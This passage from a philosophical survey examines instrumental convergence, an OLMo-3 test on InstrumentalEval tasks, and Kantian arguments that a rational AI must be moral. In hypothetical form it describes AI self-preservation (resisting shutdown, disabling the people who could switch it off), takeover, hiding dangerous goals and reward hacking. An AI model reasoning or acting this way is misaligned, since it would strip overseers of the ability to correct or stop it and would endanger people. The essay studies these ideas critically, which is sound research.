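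Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself now of the means one will later need for one's end. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent never fails at the goal while it still has it. But the reply doesn't depend on any later failure. The guest on the windowsill was already irrational before the flames arrived. An agent that deliberately erases a goal it still has seems to be in the same position, so the timing problem is a poor argument about that agent. It is a good argument about an agent that simply stops intending the end, as people do when they change their minds, because there may be no moment at which that agent has the end and rejects the means.

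### An agent that makes ten paperclips a day

Suppose an agent with the goal of making paperclips can make 10 a day for two days. On the first evening, it can press a button that replaces this goal with the goal of making staples. If it doesn't press the button, it will make 20 paperclips. If it does, it will make 10 paperclips on the first day and 10 staples on the second. Whether pressing the button is rational depends on the standard we apply.

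| Standard | Leaves the button alone | Presses the button | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-scope rule | Coherent | Coherent if it has given up the end of making 20 paperclips | Either is allowed |
| Utility function fixed at the start | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Leave it alone |
| Whichever goal it has each day | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Indifferent |

Suppose the agent intends to make 20 paperclips and believes it will do so only if it intends to leave the button alone. Under the wide-scope rule, it is incoherent if it keeps this end and this belief, even for a minute, without intending to leave the button alone. It can avoid the incoherence either by forming that intention or by giving up the end before it presses the button, and the rule doesn't favour either option.

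A fixed utility function does favour not pressing, because it counts the paperclips at the end of the second day, whatever the agent wants by then, and pressing would leave 10 instead of 20. The agent should press if someone reliably offers to make 15 more on the second day in return, since the total would then be 25. If the offer were only 60% likely to be honoured, the expected total would be 10 + 0.6 × 15 = 19, and the agent should refuse.

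An agent that scores each day by the goal it has that day doesn't mind switching goals if a staple counts for as much under the new goal as a paperclip did under the old one. It would prefer to switch to an easier one. If pressing the button gave it a goal on which it could score 1,000 the next day, it would expect a total of 1,010 by pressing and only 20 by refusing.

A fixed utility function usually leads an agent to preserve its goals, but the instrumental principle alone does not. Defenders of convergence typically assume something like a fixed function, but an agent can be good at finding means without evaluating its future that way. Southan said in an online discussion that the paper has a narrow target, and found it plausible that AI systems will have self-preserving preferences for other reasons.

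### How strong the convergence is

Gallow asks what we should expect an ideally rational agent to choose when we know nothing about its desires. In this model, a desire function assigns each possible world a number for how well it satisfies the agent, and we sample the function at random. We don't expect any world to satisfy the agent better than another, and learning how much it likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others.

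The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of two acts. With three or more acts, though, some may be more likely than others to be the best. An act that is certain to produce one world has the same value as that world, which may be very high or very low. The value of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average, so it is usually middling and less likely to be the highest. If the values are drawn from a normal distribution, the agent is therefore more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The difference can be slight. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. In a one-off choice among n acts that differ in their possible outcomes, the probability of choosing each act is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 25% for three acts.

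In sequences of decisions, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom predicted, and a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. An agent that improves its own mind may even leave more to chance, because it doesn't know what it will choose afterwards. Gallow concludes that these results at best weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

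Gallow's results depend a lot on sampling desires at random. In the model, an agent that loves a world with 1,000 paperclips is no more likely than any other agent to love a world with 1,001. The goals people worry about are different, since an agent that wants paperclips will want more of them in almost any world, and extra steel will usually help. The results count heavily against the idea that convergence follows from rationality plus total ignorance of the agent's desires, but much less against convergence among agents with familiar, open-ended goals.

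Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks the prior question of what it means to "promote" a goal. It might mean making the goal more likely to be achieved, as Bostrom's wording suggests, or making the world fit the goal better. Sharadin argues that neither account supports a dangerous form of convergence. Christian Tarsney is less sceptical. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), he finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but he thinks it may predict little, because we often can't tell which option would give an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

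Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an existential threat requires much more than Bostrom's thesis. Power would have to be useful for many goals, many agents would have to pursue it, and they would have to pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

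Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, it shows that if we shuffle any assignment of rewards to states in every possible way, at least as many shufflings favour the path with more options as the path with fewer. Shutdown leads only to itself, so most shufflings favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. The theorem then implies that most shufflings favour Dreamland. If real agents would go there, the danger is easy to remove. If they would instead recognise that Dreamland is little different from being switched off, then counting states was a poor guide to what they want.

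This objection is stronger than Thorstad's evidence that AI systems would have moral scruples. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and the answer was no, on moral grounds. But a system's answer to such a question is weak evidence of how it would act, and Thorstad notes that an AI with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them.

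### A test on OLMo-3

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for signs of convergence in the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released checkpoints (saved versions) from several stages of training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checked the model's answers to tasks such as mathematics and coding problems and rewarded the correct ones. This stage is a natural place to look for convergent goals because it optimises behaviour directly against an objective.

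The researchers gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 tasks from a benchmark called InstrumentalEval, which covers evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned and deception. In one task, the model helps organise a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and is invited to describe steps that people might not notice. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

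| Checkpoint | Share of responses counted as instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitation training | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Between the end of imitation training and the final version, the model stopped giving instrumental responses on 13 tasks and began giving them on 3. The fall is statistically significant, with reported p-values between 0.009 and 0.03 that vary by test and between sections of the paper. For a larger model in the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the researchers compared only these two stages and found that the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. Prompt wording did not seem to explain the pattern, although the controls could detect only simple linear effects.

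The peak at step 200 is less certain than the final fall. When the researchers had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same responses, the two judges agreed on 68.8% of them on average, but only 55.3% at step 200 and 88.2% for the final model. The researchers also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off a model that had learned to reason longer before proposing anything.

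These results count against the simple expectation that more reinforcement learning always makes a model more likely to behave this way. They don't refute Bostrom, because his claim is about capable agents that pursue goals, and a model that answers short hypothetical questions may not be such an agent. Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewards for correct mathematics and code give a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. The final model may have stopped reasoning in these ways, or only become less likely to write such reasoning down.

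## Kantian arguments that a rational AI would have to be moral

The convergent instrumental goals would be much less worrying in an AI with good final goals. But Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. A superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses humans in almost every field) could therefore have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal, and could be willing to kill anyone who got in its way.

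A simple Kantian argument seems to rule this out:

1. Any fully rational agent accepts morality.
2. A superintelligence would be fully rational.
3. Therefore, a superintelligence would accept morality.

### Intelligence without full rationality

Bostrom replies that a superintelligence might not be fully rational, since by "intelligence" he means skill at finding means to ends. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them is moved by them, an agent might reason flawlessly about means and still lack whatever else it takes to grasp those facts.

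This reply doesn't require Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. Even if Hume was wrong and believing that killing is wrong gives an agent some motive not to kill, the agent might have a stronger desire that overrides that motive, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the belief.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against treating it as a claim about which goals AI systems are likely to have. The thesis also has exceptions. For example, an agent that badly wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

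Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, sets such goals aside and argues that an opponent of the thesis has to believe there is some goal that no efficient real-world system could pursue. The opponent also has to believe that a human society would fail to build such a system even with a million years and vast resources, and that a wealthy society would fail if it pursued the goal directly. This is hard to believe about most wicked goals, since human societies have organised conquest and slavery very efficiently. A Kantian can say that those societies were not fully rational, but they were still effective enough to be dangerous.

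To show that a dangerous AI would have to be moral, a Kantian needs to derive morality from something every effective agent must have. Alan Gewirth tried to derive it from acting for a purpose, and Christine Korsgaard from taking the means to one's ends.

### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

Gewirth (1912–2004) was an American philosopher who published his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, applied it to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he means AI with at least human levels of autonomy and rationality. In outline, any agent must reason as follows:

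1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good, at least in the sense that I want to achieve it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them.
6. So I must accept that every agent with purposes has a right to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth called the resulting rule the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect other agents' freedom and well-being as well as their own.

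Kornai points out that freedom and well-being are among the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom expect advanced AI to have. Gewirth makes the stronger claim that they are necessary for action. This may be too strong for some artificial agents. A program whose only goal is to send one message needs very little freedom, and only for a moment. Even if Gewirth is right, needing freedom gives an AI a reason to protect its own freedom, perhaps by disabling the people who could switch it off. Whether it must also respect those people's freedom depends on the steps in Gewirth's argument that deal with rights.

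The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful. Gewirth argues that if I deny that others ought to leave me my freedom, I must accept that they may take it away, and I can't accept this while regarding my freedom as necessary. But I can refuse to put up with interference without believing that it is wrong. If two shipwrecked sailors each need the only plank to survive, each may fight for it without thinking that the other has a duty to let go.

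Gewirth moves from my right to everyone's by arguing that I claim my right because I am an agent with purposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that this justification applies equally to other agents, so I must grant them the right too. This is good reasoning if I have claimed a right in the ordinary sense, one that gives other people a reason to respect it. But an AI might mean only that, given its own goal of making paperclips, others ought to stay out of its way. It can then consistently accept that a rival AI has an equally good basis for saying the same, given the goal of making staples, but this doesn't imply that the paperclip maker has any reason to leave its rival alone.

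### Kornai's proposal and its difficulties

Kornai wanted a guarantee that does not depend on controlling an AI physically or specifying its goals. He estimated that safety from extinction would require at most one error in 10⁶⁴ logic operations, while the best physical measurements are accurate to about 12 digits. Mathematical proof can give a stronger guarantee than physical measurement. For example, no AI will ever square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its goals or methods. Kornai hoped that logic could bind an AI to Gewirth's principle in the same way, if someone turned the argument for it into a formally verified proof.

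The philosopher E. J. Bond complained that in Gewirth's theory "moral evil is reduced to logical error". Kornai replies that this is what he wants, since more competent AIs would then be less wicked. But the comparison with squaring the circle is misleading, because that construction is impossible, whereas agents can be inconsistent and so could still commit murder even if it were proved inconsistent.

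Kornai acknowledges much of this problem. He notes that people often live with contradictions and deceive themselves, and that AIs might refuse to be rational. An AI might also fail to recognise humans as purposive agents, much as people have denied others' rights by declaring them subhuman. He hopes that AIs that follow the principle would be fitter than those that don't and would restrain the others, but admits this is speculative.

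### What the computer-checked proof establishes

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. They first proved that each agent must say "I have a right to my freedom and well-being." In April 2019 they added the stronger theorem that, from every agent's point of view, all purposive agents have this right.

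The proof uses Gewirth's claims that agents regard their purposes as good, that whatever they need for a good purpose is also good, and that every purpose requires freedom and well-being. These were not enough. *Theory GewirthArgument*, the annotated proof file, contains six further premises, which are roughly:

- It is possible for anyone to have freedom and well-being.
- It is possible for anyone to lack them.
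- If something is good for an agent as a matter of definition, and is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
- Anyone who is a purposive agent from their own point of view is one from everybody's point of view.
- Someone is interfering with a state of affairs if and only if that state cannot actually come about.

The premise about interference oddly implies that if an earthquake has made my well-being impossible, some individual is interfering with it.

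The premise that turns "good" into "ought" matters more. In the formal language, things are good for a particular agent, but the "ought" is not relative to anyone. So if freedom is by definition good for me, it ought to be the case that I have it, and the same goes for every other agent. The shipwrecked sailors and the paperclip maker would reject this step. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say it was the weakest premise they could find that made the proof work.

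Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, also used software to check that the premises do not contradict one another, but consistent premises can still be false. They say that they do not aim to defend Gewirth, and they describe the problems they fixed as minor. At least one of those problems is serious for Kornai's purposes. He wanted a proof with no additional axioms, so that any reasoning agent would have to accept the conclusion, but an amoral AI can reject this proof by rejecting its premise about what ought to be.

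### Korsgaard's argument from means to ends

Korsgaard (2008), in *The normativity of instrumental reason* (first published in 1997), argues that the instrumental principle cannot be the only requirement of practical reason. Suppose Ana has decided to learn the piano but watches television every evening instead of practising. If her end is just whatever she most wants at the time, then her end each evening is to watch television, and she is taking effective means to it. To explain why she is failing, we have to say that her decision gives her a reason to practise even when she would rather not. Korsgaard concludes that nothing could require us to take the means to our ends unless other principles directed us to adopt certain ends.

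Korsgaard is right that an end must be more than the strongest current desire. But an intention is also more than a desire, and Ana can keep her intention to learn the piano while wanting to watch television. On the wide-scope reading, she is incoherent because she intends the end but not the means, whether or not the piano is worth learning. The ruler who won't kill her rival is incoherent in the same way, although hardly anyone thinks she ought to stay in power.

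Korsgaard could ask why Ana should care about being coherent. Kolodny's doubts about whether we have reason to be rational show that this is a hard question, but there are possible responses besides adding morality. In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay doubts that there is an instrumental norm at all. A principle about which ends to adopt also need not be moral. It might be that Ana should pursue whatever she cares about most in the long run.

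In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard gives a separate argument for morality. Humans are reflective, so we can notice a desire and ask whether to act on it. Answering requires reasons, which we get from identities we value, such as being a parent, a nurse or a friend. We can give up any one of these identities, but without any we would have no reason to do anything. We need such identities because we are reflective beings, so Korsgaard argues that anyone who treats anything as a reason must value being such a being. She calls this valuing one's own humanity. She then argues that reasons are public, not private, so we must also value the humanity of others.

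An opponent can deny that we must value our own humanity. A person may need money for everything she values without valuing money for its own sake, and an agent might likewise value its ability to reflect only as a means. The step from valuing our own humanity to valuing other people's depends on the claim that reasons are public. Korsgaard grants that if reasons were private, consistency would not force me to take yours into account. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, doubts that her theory of agency can support the social relations she needs. Gewirth's argument has much the same gap.

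### Enoch's "shmagency" objection

The philosopher David Enoch challenged arguments of this kind in 2006. Even if being an agent involves valuing humanity, someone can still ask why they should be an agent and not a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without that commitment. Similarly, anyone who plays chess has to try to checkmate the opponent, but someone moving the pieces for fun may not care whether this counts as chess.

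Luca Ferrero and others have replied that we can stop playing chess but cannot step outside agency, because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, which is what agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game does not give us a reason to play it well. A prisoner who must play in the warden's chess tournament may still have no reason to try to win.

The appeal to inescapability seems to have some force against a human sceptic, who does deliberate and ask for reasons. It has much less force against an AI that finds effective means to its goal without evaluating whether the goal is worth pursuing. If such an AI isn't an agent in Korsgaard's sense, her conclusion does not apply to it, but it may still be able to build factories and resist shutdown.

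A richer definition of agency would help Korsgaard derive morality, but fewer systems would meet it. Samuel reports something like a consensus among philosophers that nothing substantive follows from a conception of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial. Samuel proposes that being an agent partly consists in mutual recognition between agents. This may bring agency closer to morality, but a dangerous AI might not share such recognition with anyone.

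### Whether "intelligence" has two meanings

It may be hard to build a system that can overpower humanity but cannot question its own goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape our control is about general intelligence, which includes every important human ability, but the claim that intelligence can go with any goal is only about instrumental intelligence. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals, so they conclude that the argument is invalid.

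Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program. Writers on AI risk suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Both thoughts require reasoning about much more than the game. Müller and Cannon ask why the program could think of them but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think such a limit would be arbitrary.

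Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligence could consider any thought that humans can, including moral ones. It could learn that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the world's happiness, but if its only goal is to win at Go, it can accept these facts and continue with its plan. Its choice of which thoughts to act on is therefore not arbitrary, because it picks those that help it win.

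The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not see that another goal was better and switch to it. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been simply to maximise paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, since it assumes that an AI can have such a fixed goal. Müller and Cannon's challenge is therefore stronger against predictions about a system whose goals are still vague or conflicting, because such a system may have no settled standard for rejecting a new goal.

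Häggström thinks three claims would together refute his position: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and he doubts it but doesn't rule it out. Intermediate possibilities also exist, in which reflection would lead AIs towards one of several goals, but not just any goal.

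An AI that converged on the true morality might still be dangerous to humans. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) suggests that superintelligences might discover a higher purpose to which humans do not matter. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that discovers that pleasure is the only good. It might turn all available matter, including humans, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

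### Moral understanding and moral motivation

Müller and Cannon's objection assumes that an AI that understood morality would probably come to act on it. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still not want to act on their conclusions.

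Humans revise their goals after thinking about them, so Dung needs to explain why an AI might not. Dung suggests that our final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This seems too narrow, since people also pursue friendship and justice for their own sake. Dung's other suggestion, that human and artificial minds may differ in whether they revise their goals, is more plausible.

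A Kantian might appeal to moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41% of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% favoured the opposite view. Weaker versions of internalism apply only to people who are practically rational or psychologically normal, and a superintelligence might be neither.

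Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make us safe. Strong internalists allow that there could be an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who always knows the right answer and never cares. They deny only that the professor's statements express genuine moral judgments. In the same way, if an AI said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, they would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Dung's argument seems right, and it also applies to attempts to build acceptance of morality into the definition of full rationality, since calling the AI irrational would not change what it does.

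Dung discusses a more empirical argument from Peter Railton. Evidence about psychopaths and others suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely connected with learning to respond well to the world in general. If so, a system that became generally intelligent might usually acquire moral abilities too. Dung replies that a system could have these abilities without being motivated to use them. Railton's argument could still bear on how likely an AI is to be moral, but it wouldn't show that an immoral AI is impossible.

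Dung finds some support for orthogonality in reinforcement learning. Developers can reward a system for almost anything, and it may become very good at earning the reward. Some game-playing programs have learned to move endlessly in circles because this earned points, although it made no sense as a way of playing. Dung leaves open whether training with just any reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

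### Designing AI to reason about ends

Developers could also try to build moral reasoning into AI deliberately. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, propose systems that reason about which ends are worth having as well as how to achieve them. They don't claim that machines have, or ever will have, the freedom that Kant thought autonomy requires. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, give the example of Ebenezer, who consistently prefers money to everything else. An assistant that only worked out his preferences would help him get richer, while one that could assess his ends might help him live better. One worry is paternalism, since Ebenezer may not want an assistant that overrules him.

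*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) also treats morality as something to build into an AI. It turns Kant's universal law formula into a formal logic that an AI could use to evaluate an action together with its purpose. The paper endorses the view that designers must supply the moral axioms, because an AI could not validly infer what ought to be from facts alone. If Gewirth's argument had worked as Kornai hoped, an AI could have derived its basic moral principle from the fact that it acts for purposes.
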